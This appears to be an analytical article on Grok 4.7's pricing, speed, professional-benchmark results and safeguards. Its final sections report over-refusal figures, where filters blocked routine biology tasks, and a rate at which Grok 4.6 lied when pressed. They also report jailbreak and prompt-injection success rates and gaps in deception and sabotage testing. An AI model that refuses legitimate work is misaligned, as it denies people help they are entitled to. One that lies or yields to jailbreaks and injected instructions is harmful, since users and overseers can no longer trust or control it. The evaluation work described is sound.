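Cached input is an exception to Grok's price advantage over Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists $0.40 per million cached tokens for Sol, while SpaceXAI charges $0.50 for Grok 4.7. The 100,000-token step that costs 6.8 cents with Grok would cost 9.3 cents with Sol, which makes Grok 27% cheaper, compared with 52% if all the tokens were new. The half-price claim is therefore much more accurate for a single large request than for an agent's fortieth step.

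Actu Alt Plus adds the price of a million input tokens to that of a million output tokens, which gives $8 for Grok 4.7 and $60 for Astra. It calculates that a team spending $1,000 a month on Astra would spend about $133 on Grok for the same number of tokens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Grok used so many more tokens than Astra that its run cost more.

Astra also charges more for long prompts, $20 for input and $75 for output, so this kind of surcharge is not peculiar to Grok.

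### Why the same token price can mean a dearer task

The cost of an agent's work grows faster than the number of steps. If an agent takes twice as many steps, the harness sends twice as many prompts, and the average prompt is about twice as long because it includes a longer history. The model therefore processes about four times as much text.

In Artificial Analysis' August results on its private test of long office tasks, Claude Opus 5 took about twice as many turns as Grok 4.6 and used about four times as many input tokens (about 2 billion versus 0.5 billion). Grok 4.6 was cheap partly because it stopped early. A successor that works longer and checks its work more loses some of that saving, even at the same price per token.

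In the same article, Artificial Analysis wrote that the output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads". This is true when a model thinks at length about one question, but input made up most of the cost in Artificial Analysis's later tests of Grok 4.6, which were largely agent tasks. At xhigh effort, Grok 4.6 read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million, about 57 input tokens for each output token. Even if SpaceXAI billed all that input at the cached rate, output would make up only about 17% of the cost.

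Grok's output becomes more expensive than a rival's only beyond the margins of 4.2 and 3.3 times, but output is a small part of the bill on agent tasks. Grok could stay well within those margins and still cost more overall if it took many more steps.

Conversely, a model with a higher price per token can save money by using fewer tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls cost per task the "true north star metric" for this reason. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but makes up much of the difference by needing fewer tokens for the same problem. According to Actu Alt Plus, Astra's cost per run rose by 14.6% even though the model used 42.7% fewer tokens, which is consistent with a doubling of the price per token.

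In July, Techzine pointed out that GLM-5.2's output price of $4.40 per million tokens was lower than Grok 4.5's, but that GLM-5.2 reasoned for so long that Grok would be cheaper in practice. Grok 4.7 is now open to the same criticism, that long reasoning can cancel out a lower token price.

### The cost per task that Artificial Analysis measured

Grok 4.7 costs $3.74 per task at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 costs $1.86 at high, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by Digital Matters. At equal effort, Grok 4.7 costs 47% more than Grok 4.6, so it would cost about $2.73 per task at high. The new model therefore accounts for about 87 cents of the $1.88 increase, and the higher effort setting accounts for about $1.01.

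More output probably doesn't explain the whole 47% increase. Grok 4.7 produces about twice as much output as Grok 4.6, but if output were at most 17% of the bill, as in the December data, doubling it would add no more than 17%. The rest would have to come from input, which is consistent with a model that takes more steps. This inference is rough because the December data comes from a later version of the index with different tests.

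In Cursor's tests at high effort, Grok 4.7 was cheaper than Grok 4.6 on CursorBench 4.0 but more expensive on version 4.1. Buyers moving from Grok 4.6 should probably plan for a larger bill, but the 47% increase is not a reliable forecast for any particular kind of work.

According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by adding up the cost of input, cached input, storing text in the cache, reasoning and answers for each test, then dividing by the number of tasks. It then averages the results across tests, using the same weights as the Intelligence Index.

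The measured cost per task changes when the tests change. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis replaced a test of customer service in banking with one of office automation and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a longer time limit, so its August costs can't be compared with its September ones. By December, on another new version of the tests, Grok 4.6 at xhigh cost $4.68 per task, although SpaceXAI had not changed its token prices.

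An average task of this kind is also unlike most real ones. The October version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives a set of 3,000 factual questions a weight of 15%, the same as a set of 70 long scientific tasks in a terminal. Tests that the model answers without tools make up 30% of the total weight. A company that uses Grok only as an agent will probably pay more per task than the average, and one that uses it only to answer questions will probably pay much less.

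By the September figures, xhigh effort costs about 37% more than high effort but doesn't raise Grok 4.7's score on the Intelligence Index, so it is poor value for general work.

### Is it twice as fast?

SpaceXAI did not publish Grok 4.7's speed in tokens per second, and Franzen found no independent measurements on launch day. But the company says it serves the model at the same speed as Grok 4.6, so measurements of earlier Grok models are a reasonable guide to its speed.

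The table below shows Artificial Analysis' measurements. The speeds for Grok 4.6 are from *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* and *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*, both by Artificial Analysis. Sonnet 5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Each row is a separate comparison, and the methods changed over time, so figures from different rows aren't comparable.

| Measure | Grok | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed | 4.5, high: 60 tokens per second | Sol, max: 102 |
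| Output speed | 4.6, high: 59 tokens per second | Sol, max: 65 |
| Output speed | 4.6, xhigh: 55 tokens per second | Sonnet 5, max: 70 |
| Time to complete a short answer | 4.5, high: 19 seconds | Sol, max: 97 seconds |
| Time per index task, 15 November | 4.6, xhigh: 15.0 minutes | Median model: 13.2 minutes |
| Time per index task, 1 December | 4.6, xhigh: 12.8 minutes | Median model: 11.7 minutes |

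In all three comparisons, the rival model generates output faster than Grok. Techzine reported 80 tokens per second for Grok 4.5 in July, but even that would be slower than the 102 that Artificial Analysis measured for Sol.

For a short answer, though, Grok 4.5 finished about five times as fast as Sol. Sol writes quickly once it starts, but at its highest effort it thought for about 92 seconds first, compared with 11 for Grok. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* reports a longer wait for Sol at max effort, about 146 seconds. It also reports that the last step up in effort added 53 seconds to the wait and two points to Sol's index score.

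On 15 November, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took 9 seconds to begin its answer at low effort, 22 at medium, 29 at high and 33 at xhigh. So SpaceXAI can fairly claim to be more than twice as fast as Sol when both models run at their highest effort and the user wants a short answer. Someone using Sol at a lower setting would see a smaller difference, or none.

Grok 4.6 was 9% to 14% slower at completing tasks than the median model in its price bracket. Artificial Analysis estimates task times by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, so they exclude the time the agent's tools take to run. Grok 4.7's longer output would put it further behind the median. On a long coding job, customers would notice this delay far more than the few seconds saved at the start.

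The main weakness of this evidence is that a model's speed depends on how busy its servers are. Grok 4.6's output speed at xhigh rose from 65 to 76 tokens per second between 15 November and 1 December, possibly because customers were moving to Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7, the newer and busier model, could well be slower, so a direct measurement of its speed would be more useful than any of these figures.

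### What the fast variant buys

If the standard Grok 4.7 generates about 76 tokens per second, the fast variant should reach about 150, which is about 1.5 times Sol's best measured speed and about twice Sonnet 5's. "Twice as fast" would therefore be a fair description. But the fast variant costs $4 for input, the same as Sol, and $12 for output, 60% of Sol's price. On these figures, a customer can get roughly twice the speed of some rivals or half the price of Sol, but not both.

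The fast variant speeds up only the output, but SpaceXAI charges double for both input and output. On an agent task, most of the extra cost is therefore for input.

Paying twice the price for twice the speed is worthwhile for a well-paid programmer who would otherwise sit waiting, but not for a job that runs overnight. In Grok 4.6's December figures, used here as a stand-in, an average index task takes 12.8 minutes and costs $4.68. At twice the speed and price, it would take 6.4 minutes and cost $9.36. The customer would pay an extra $4.68 to save 6.4 minutes, or about $44 per hour saved.

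### Which work Grok 4.7 does more cheaply

Grok 4.7's price advantage is clearest when the prompt is under 200,000 tokens and the task involves a lot of new text but few steps, such as summarising a long report, comparing two contracts or reviewing a large piece of code in one go. A job with 100,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output costs $0.23 with Grok. The same number of tokens would cost $0.50 with Sol, about $0.63 with Opus 5, and $1.25 with Fable 5.1 or Astra.

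On a job like this, Grok would have to write 50,000 tokens, ten times as many as Sol, before it cost as much. High effort, the default, is therefore affordable. But Muse Spark 1.3 and GLM 5.3, which have lower list prices than Grok, would also cost less here, at about 15 and 16 cents. Grok makes sense only if its answers are noticeably better than theirs.

For short, easy requests, Grok at low effort is cheap, but Sol may be cheaper. On Artificial Analysis's August index, Grok 4.6 at low effort cost $0.25 per task and Sonnet 5 cost at least $0.42, while Dubach estimates $0.18 for Sol at low effort. On the September version, Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.6 at $0.48 and Sol at $0.26. Grok cost more per task than Sol despite its lower token price, which suggests that it used considerably more tokens. These figures are for the older Grok, but Grok 4.7 hasn't been shown to use fewer tokens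 on such tasks in general. SpaceXAI also sells cheaper models that may be good enough for simple requests, such as Grok 4.3, which Mem0 lists at $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output.

The August figures were also close at the top of the range, where Grok 4.6 at high and Sol at max both scored 61. Grok cost $0.84 per task and Sol an estimated $0.95. Grok's output price was 80% lower than Sol's on 12 August, but a finished task cost only about 12% less. Since then, Sol has become cheaper per token and Grok has started using more tokens, so that saving may well have disappeared.

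Judging by the CursorBench 4.0 costs, medium or high effort is the best choice for coding jobs of moderate length. Grok's advantage disappears on longer and more varied agent work. Fable 5.2 costs almost the same per task as Grok on Artificial Analysis' coding index and scores much higher. Failed tasks still cost money, so a company doing this kind of work would pay less per successful result with Fable 5.2.

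## Results in office, legal, clinical and engineering work

Grok 4.7 compares better with its rivals in some kinds of professional work than in programming. In SpaceXAI's launch figures, it is just behind Claude Fable 5.1 in office work, further behind in clinical reasoning, and ahead in law and electrical engineering.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
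| GDPval (Elo) | 1695 | 1605 | 1735 | not listed |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1657 | 1546 | 1678 | 1487 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 48.5% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| EEBench | 64.0% | 53.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |

As in the coding tests, Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort, Grok 4.6 at high and the competing models at max. SpaceXAI also reports a GDPval score of 1542 for GPT-6 Astra.

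### GDPval and Elo scores

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that people do at work in 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one example, a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show where every microphone, amplifier and speaker goes, and the brief specifies details such as the position of the drummer's speaker. The model gets a command line and web access, and has to produce the finished PDF.

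SpaceXAI labels its chart "GDPval", but the scores look like those of GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs. In GDPval-AA, AI judges compare two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and pick the better one. The results of many comparisons are used to calculate each model's Elo score, a rating method from chess.

Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Grok 4.7 is 153 points above Astra, so judges should prefer its work about 71% of the time. They should prefer it to Grok 4.6's about 63% of the time and to Fable 5.1's about 44%.

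An Elo score measures only how a model does against other models, so if two stage plans both leave out the drummer's microphone, one of them still wins the comparison.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, objected in June to the benchmark's AI judges and unclear human baseline, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). The baseline looks odd. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human experts' work at about 1000, and Grok 4.6 had 1753 in August, which implies that the judges would prefer its work to an expert's about 99 times in 100. It seems likelier that the judges favor things a client would not pay for than that Grok had far surpassed human professionals at their own jobs, because the same models often fail Harvey's legal tasks.

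### Why Grok 4.6 lost 148 points in a month

Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.6 at 1753 in August, but SpaceXAI's September chart shows it at 1605. The model had not changed, and the lower rating is probably due to an update on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its sampling and re-anchored the Elo scale.

If re-anchoring lowers every model's score by 148 points, the gaps between models and their expected win rates stay the same, but scores from the old and new scales can't be compared directly. Comparing Grok 4.6's old score of 1753 with Grok 4.7's new score of 1695 would suggest that the new model loses to the old one 58% of the time, when on a single scale it should win 63% of the time.

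The change in the scale's zero point probably doesn't fully explain Grok 4.6's lower score. In August, Grok 4.6 was roughly level with Claude Fable 5, but in SpaceXAI's chart it is 130 points behind Fable 5.1. Some of that gap may be due to Anthropic's progress between the two versions, and some may come from the new sampling. AA-Briefcase had the same kind of update on the same day, and Grok 4.6's score there fell much less, from 1577 to 1546.

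The scale has since changed again. Version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600, and Fable 5.1 now scores 1767. In late November, Grok 4.7 was not among the top 15 entries, the 15th of which scored 1730. Its absence doesn't indicate a decline, because if it were still 40 points behind Fable 5.1, it would score about 1727.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects. According to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, it has 91 tasks in four projects, each representing several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The model has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including requirements that the instructions don't state, and deliver a spreadsheet, presentation or memo.

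Each piece of work gets one mark from a pass-fail checklist and two from comparisons with another model's work, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three into one Elo score, so win rates estimated from Elo gaps are rougher here than on GDPval. By this rough estimate, Grok 4.7 should win about 47% of comparisons with Fable 5.1 and 73% with Sol.

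The AA-Briefcase result is the best evidence that Grok 4.7 is a strong office model. The test's tasks are private, so developers have less chance to train for them than for the 220 public tasks in GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis also seems to trust AA-Briefcase more. By version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, it had dropped GDPval-AA, which once had the largest weight, and given AA-Briefcase a weight of 15%.

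### Why the legal scores are so low

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, wrote the Legal Agent Benchmark. In one task, the agent has to read the contracts of a company that a client is buying and report which ones a change of ownership would affect. The task has 57 grading criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents.

The agent passes only if it meets all 57. Harvey's reason, quoted in ClawdBytes (2026), is that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful". A missed risk could change the price or be discovered after the deal closes.

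Under this rule, a model that meets most criteria can still fail almost every task. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all 57 only about 5% of the time. Raising that chance to 97% more than triples the score, to about 18%.

Real results show a similar effect. In November, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of Harvey's test. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, met 94.6% and passed 16.3%.

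In Artificial Analysis' version of the test, Grok meets 92.8% of the criteria, which would leave about four points missing on a 57-point list. Its 19.6% score therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of its legal work is worthless, but a lawyer can't tell from the document which points are missing.

### Why the legal scores are so far apart

The marking rule magnifies small differences, but it doesn't explain why Grok leads. SpaceXAI lists both Fable and Sol at max effort, so low effort settings can't be the reason.

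Refusals probably don't explain Fable 5.1's low score. When Fable 5 declined a request in Artificial Analysis' tests, an older Claude model took over. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that this had happened on only one of 120 legal tasks. Refusals would matter much only if Fable 5.1 were far more cautious than Fable 5.

The setup matters more. In that July test, Fable 5 scored 14.2%, over twice what SpaceXAI reports for its successor. Artificial Analysis used its own harness and a single AI judge, whereas Harvey's method averages the pass rates of two AI judges. SpaceXAI's figures seem to come from Harvey's method, because 19.6% of 120 tasks is about 23.5 tasks, and a single judge would pass a whole number of tasks.

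Harvey's original harness also had faults. A run could fail when the model's context window overflowed. Vals AI fixed this and several other problems before its November run, and Grok 4.7 still scored 18.3%, compared with 7.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.0% for Fable 5.2. This supports SpaceXAI's figure, and Grok has a large lead over these rivals under Harvey's rules.

Some of that lead may come from Grok's training in checking its own work. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found that agents that revised a document after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are sizeable for a test on which the best model then scored 7.1%, but they are correlations and far too small to explain a 13-point lead over Fable 5.1.

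It is less certain that Grok's lead reflects better legal work. In the Vals AI results, a small model called MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 13.3% at $0.09 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.2% at $21.81. Opus 5.5 is one of the strongest models on sale, so the test probably rewards a particular habit, such as mentioning every point that might be relevant. Developers can train for this kind of marking using a set of similar tasks that Harvey has published. SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention such training.

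A model that tries to cover everything has more chances to invent facts. In Harvey's studies with lawyers, these hallucinations strongly affected which documents the lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey on a new version of the test that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader on a substantive point.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives Grok 4.7 a score of 9.4% under this rule and GPT-6 Astra 8.6%, a difference of about one task in 120. Grok averaged 0.74 material hallucinations per task, and Astra 0.03. If these hallucinations were distributed at random, about half of Grok's documents would contain at least one, compared with 3% of Astra's. A law firm could reasonably choose Astra for that reason alone, since a false statement about a contract is harder to spot than a missing checklist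 item.

The hallucination check doesn't fully explain the difference from the Vals AI results, though. Fable 5.2 and Grok both invent 0.75 facts per task, yet Fable is only 2.2 points behind Grok here, compared with 13.3 in the Vals AI results. The different harness and judges are a more likely cause. Grok 4.7 is one of the three judges on this version, but Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favour their own work.

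### Clinical reasoning

OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* uses conversations that physicians wrote with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The conversations cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians agreed on the marking criteria for each conversation, and an AI model applies these criteria to the answers. OpenAI competes with SpaceXAI, but it chose examples that were difficult for its own models, so the selection shouldn't favour OpenAI.

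Grok 4.7 scored 56.7% in SpaceXAI's table, behind Fable 5.1 at 62.1% and Sol at 60.5%. The gap with Fable is uncertain because OpenAI, which used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted for answer length, measured Fable at 58.1%. That score would put Grok 1.4 points behind Fable instead of 5.4. OpenAI also reported 60.5% for Sol. Grok is about level with Claude Opus 5, which scored 56.4%.

The length adjustment is sensible because a long answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things, and a busy doctor has to read all of it. Harvey's scoring, as Vals AI describes it, has no such adjustment, which may be one reason Grok does relatively better in law than in medicine.

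### Electrical engineering

EEBench tests whether an agent can do useful work on electronic hardware. It comes from the makers of atopile, a tool for describing circuits in code. Much of the grading relies on software. For example, atopile's solver can check whether a design stays within its voltage and temperature limits when small variations between components add up. Simulations and automatic rule checks test for other faults.

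Grok's lead over Fable 5.1 and Sol on atopile's test depends less on a judge's taste than its other leads over them. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort was already ahead of both. Atopile built the test partly to find the best model for its own agent, so the scores may also depend on how easily a model learns atopile's way of describing circuits.

### Does Grok 4.7 beat GPT-6 Astra at professional work?

SpaceXAI's GDPval chart suggests that Grok 4.7 leads in professional work by a wide margin. OpenAI described Astra as the state of the art in the same area when it launched the model. Results on the other tests are more mixed than either company claims.

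| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1695 | 1542 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1657 | about 1577 |
| Harvey's test, Vals AI | 18.3% | 7.1% |
| Harvey's test with hallucination check, Artificial Analysis | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| EEBench | 64.0% | higher |

The AA-Briefcase figure for Astra is an estimate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra about 90 points above Sol, which SpaceXAI lists at 1487. The EEBench entry relies on Deutscher's report that Astra was ahead of Grok.

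Astra did unusually badly on GDPval. Artificial Analysis rated it about 45 points below Sol, although Astra was well ahead of Sol on most other tests. Astra took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. It may have scored lower because it stops polishing sooner, and polish is easy to notice when a judge compares two documents side by side. The AA-Briefcase results fit this explanation, because Astra did better than Sol on the checklist and the analysis but worse on presentation.

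Even so, Grok's estimated 80-point lead on AA-Briefcase would mean winning about 61% of comparisons, and the test's scoring covers substance as well as looks. There is therefore decent support for the claim that Grok 4.7 produces better office documents than Astra, but not for the broader claim that it is better at professional work. Astra is ahead in clinical reasoning and circuit design, and which model leads in law depends on whether invented facts count against a model.

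AutomationBench-AA tests office work in which agents carry out steps in business software rather than produce a document. Astra scored 69% and Grok 4.6 scored 67%. The table doesn't include a result for Grok 4.7.

### Clients, liability and late errors

In all five tests, the model receives its materials and its output is graded soon afterwards. The tests don't measure how it would handle a real client, who often leaves out something important, changes the request halfway through, or asks why the report recommends one option over another. The stage plan task has an unusually complete brief, but even there the real test would be whether a sound crew could use the plan.

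Mistakes also have longer-lasting effects in actual work. AA-Briefcase represents projects that last for weeks, but each task is a separate run, and the model doesn't carry over what it submitted earlier. A wrong sales figure in the first week therefore can't spoil the forecast in the fourth, as it would in an actual project, where several people might have relied on it by then.

The consequences of a hardware error also depend on how many boards have been made. One hobbyist had a video circuit made from a design by Claude Opus 4.8, then found an error in it. The board cost $6, and adding a wire fixed it. If a company had already made 10,000 boards, the same error could mean a recall.

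A lawyer who signs a report is liable for it, whichever model wrote it, and so has to check every statement. The benchmark scores don't include the time this takes, which will be longer with a model that invents facts in half of its documents.

Companies' use of these models provides some evidence. Artificial Analysis uses Grok 4.7 to help grade legal documents, though checking a document against a list is easier than writing one. SpaceXAI's use of Claude Opus 5.5 in Grok Bot counts somewhat against Grok. Niko Grupen, head of applied research at Harvey, praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement for approaching legal work like a perceptive lawyer and for noticing unsupported assumptions. OpenAI had an interest in publishing this praise, but it came from Harvey, whose own test gives Astra less than half of Grok's score.

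## What is known about the model's safeguards

SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.7 has "an entirely new safeguard stack", meaning a new set of measures to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. It also says Grok 4.7 is the strongest model it has tested on refusals and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past those measures. Customers can't easily check how a model responds to requests from people who want to misuse it.

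SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 scored 62.4%, the top result, on a biology test from LatchBio, a company that tests AI models for biological risk. It also says the model let through 3.3% of risky prompts on HackerBench v0.3, a cybersecurity test.

SpaceXAI doesn't explain in the announcement what is new about the system. Three weeks earlier, SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) described several layers of protection for its models. The company trains the models to refuse, filters out some requests before they reach the model, and monitors sessions and users for patterns of misuse. With Grok 4.6, some of the filters ran only in certain products, so the same model could be better protected in one product than in another.

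### Two ways a safeguard can fail

Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and legitimate uses. A program that demonstrates a security flaw can help a website's owner check that the flaw is fixed, but it can also help a thief break in. A safeguard can therefore fail by allowing a harmful request or by blocking a legitimate one.

SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.7 "rarely" blocks legitimate security work, but "rarely" could describe very different outcomes. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with computer security and 100 of them mean harm. A safeguard that lets through 3.3% of harmful requests, as Grok's does, would stop about 97 of the 100. If it also blocked 0.1% of the other 9,900 requests, it would turn away about 10 legitimate users. At 2%, it would turn away 198, about twice the number of attackers stopped. The share of harmful requests let through is not enough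 to judge a safeguard, because a useless model that refused every request would score 0%, better than Grok.

### HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test

Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 had set a record on HackerBench but did not mention that SpaceXAI wrote and runs the test. The company described the previous version, v0.2, in Grok 4.6's model card. The test combines hacking exercises, requests that a model should refuse and harmless tasks that it should complete. Each model runs with its developer's standard safeguards.

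| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5, high | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 35.7% | 0.0% |

These results make it plausible that Grok 4.7 also refuses few harmless tasks. But four of the five models refused none, so the harmless tasks were probably too easy to reveal much about borderline work, where wrongful refusals are most likely.

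SpaceXAI's announcement does not include a false-refusal rate for Grok 4.7 or the number of prompts in either version of the test. A rate of 3.3% could mean one failure in 30 prompts or ten in 300, and with 30 prompts, one more failure would double the rate. The fall from 6.9% to 3.3% does not show that the new safeguards halved the failure rate, because the test changed at the same time. SpaceXAI also corrected its HackerBench figures for Grok 4.6 within five days of publishing them.

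The larger difficulty is that SpaceXAI decides which dual-use requests a model should refuse. Sol's 35.7% may partly reflect a decision by OpenAI to help with more of them. SpaceXAI trains Grok to follow SpaceXAI's own policy, so Grok should do better than its rivals on a test of that policy, even if its safeguards are no harder to bypass.

### LatchBio's biology test

LatchBio's test, BioSecBench-Refusal, is much better documented. According to the paper *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote the test's 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, which a good model completes. The other 46 are "red-team" tasks, which a good model refuses because they are fictional assignments that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

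In a round that tested 16 combinations of model and harness, nearly all refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. LatchBio says this is because safeguards react to alarming words, which are common in ordinary papers about disease. Filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4% after reasoning about them.

By contrast, LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about what a task was for. It refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50% on both. These results are still not very good in absolute terms, since Grok failed to refuse about 19 of the 46 red-team tasks, which contained concealed hazards, and failed to complete about 21 of the 61 routine tasks.

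According to SpaceXAI, the benchmark score is the harmonic mean of the rate at which a model refuses dangerous tasks and the rate at which it completes routine ones. This kind of average stays low if either rate is low. A model that refuses everything gets 0%, where an ordinary average would give it 50%. But readers can't tell from the combined score which error a model makes more often. Grok 4.7's 62.4% could come from 62.4% on both rates, or from refusing 83% of the dangerous tasks and completing only half of the routine ones. SpaceXAI published both rates for Grok 4.6, but its announcement of Grok 4.7 includes only the combined score.

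Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1%, so the improvement is 0.3 points. In a single run, refusing one more of the 46 red-team tasks would have raised Grok 4.6's score by about 1.2 points. The entirely new safeguard system therefore made no measurable difference on this test.

This may be partly because SpaceXAI had already improved Grok 4.6 after releasing it. LatchBio got much better results from the version in service at the end of August than from earlier versions with the same name, so safeguard results need a date as well as a model number.

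SpaceXAI considers wrongful refusals as serious a risk as helping someone do harm, because they can slow work such as detecting an outbreak. The harmonic mean also treats the two errors alike. Someone who fears a deliberate epidemic more than lost research time might prefer a stricter model. In LatchBio's earlier round, Claude Opus models were the strictest, refusing up to 62% of red-team tasks and up to 74% of routine ones. Grok 4.6 stopped about the same share of threats as they did, so its advantage came from allowing far more legitimate work.

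LatchBio offers audits and red-teaming to AI companies through *Latch Biosecurity*, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers it ranks. However, it publishes records of the agents' runs, so outsiders can check its judgements in a way they can't with HackerBench.

### Model cards and the safety framework

A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and risks. xAI says in *Trust & Safety* that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models, but its record is uneven. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) criticised the company for launching Grok 4 without a card, and xAI did not answer her questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about a month after her article.

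Cursor refers readers to a card for Grok 4.7, but SpaceXAI's own announcement neither links to one nor reports any results on deception or dangerous capabilities. The card for Grok 4.6 gives some idea of what the company measures, and its results are more mixed than "strongest model" suggests:

- On the company's standard set of jailbreaks, the share that worked fell from 0.73% with Grok 4.5 to 0.04% with Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.
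- When pressed to lie, Grok 4.6 did so in 1.90% of cases, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5.
- With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws. Sol scored 83.6%.
- On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, also without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, about two points more than Grok 4.5.

SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6's dual-use knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. But the framework, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), contains no numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far below them Grok 4.6 was, or whether a larger model such as Grok 4.7 would cross them.

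The framework covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. For loss of control, it plans to train models against deception and flattery, test agents in closed-off environments and monitor them after release. It calls the exact loss-of-control scenarios speculative and says it is still working on more realistic tests.

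Such tests matter more for Grok 4.7 because SpaceXAI trained it to work longer on its own. The card for Grok 4.6 describes one long run, but as evidence of ability rather than safety. An early version of the model spent five hours trying to speed up the company's software for running Grok. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which are now used in running Grok's chat product. The card includes no test of whether a model on such a run would exceed its instructions or hide a mistake.

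The company used to report more about some risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, had a section on loss of control that covered deception and sabotage. The card for Grok 4.6 keeps tests of dishonesty and flattery but has none of sabotage. The April card also included AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI reported no AgentDojo result for Grok 4.6, a serious omission for a model that works by reading other people's files and websites.

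### Outside attacks on Grok

The worst independent result is for Grok 4.5. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the safeguards of four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over a hundred times as much as for Grok 4.5.

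This result makes the model cards less reassuring, even though only 0.73% of SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks worked on the same model. Both findings can be true. If seven attacks in 1,000 nearly always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is about 0.7%, but an attacker needs only one of the seven. So even a very low average for Grok 4.7 would not show that it is hard to break.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7's new safeguards less than eight weeks after FAR.AI's report, but did not mention the report in its announcement. FAR.AI said all the weaknesses it found had known defences, so a large improvement in that time is quite possible.

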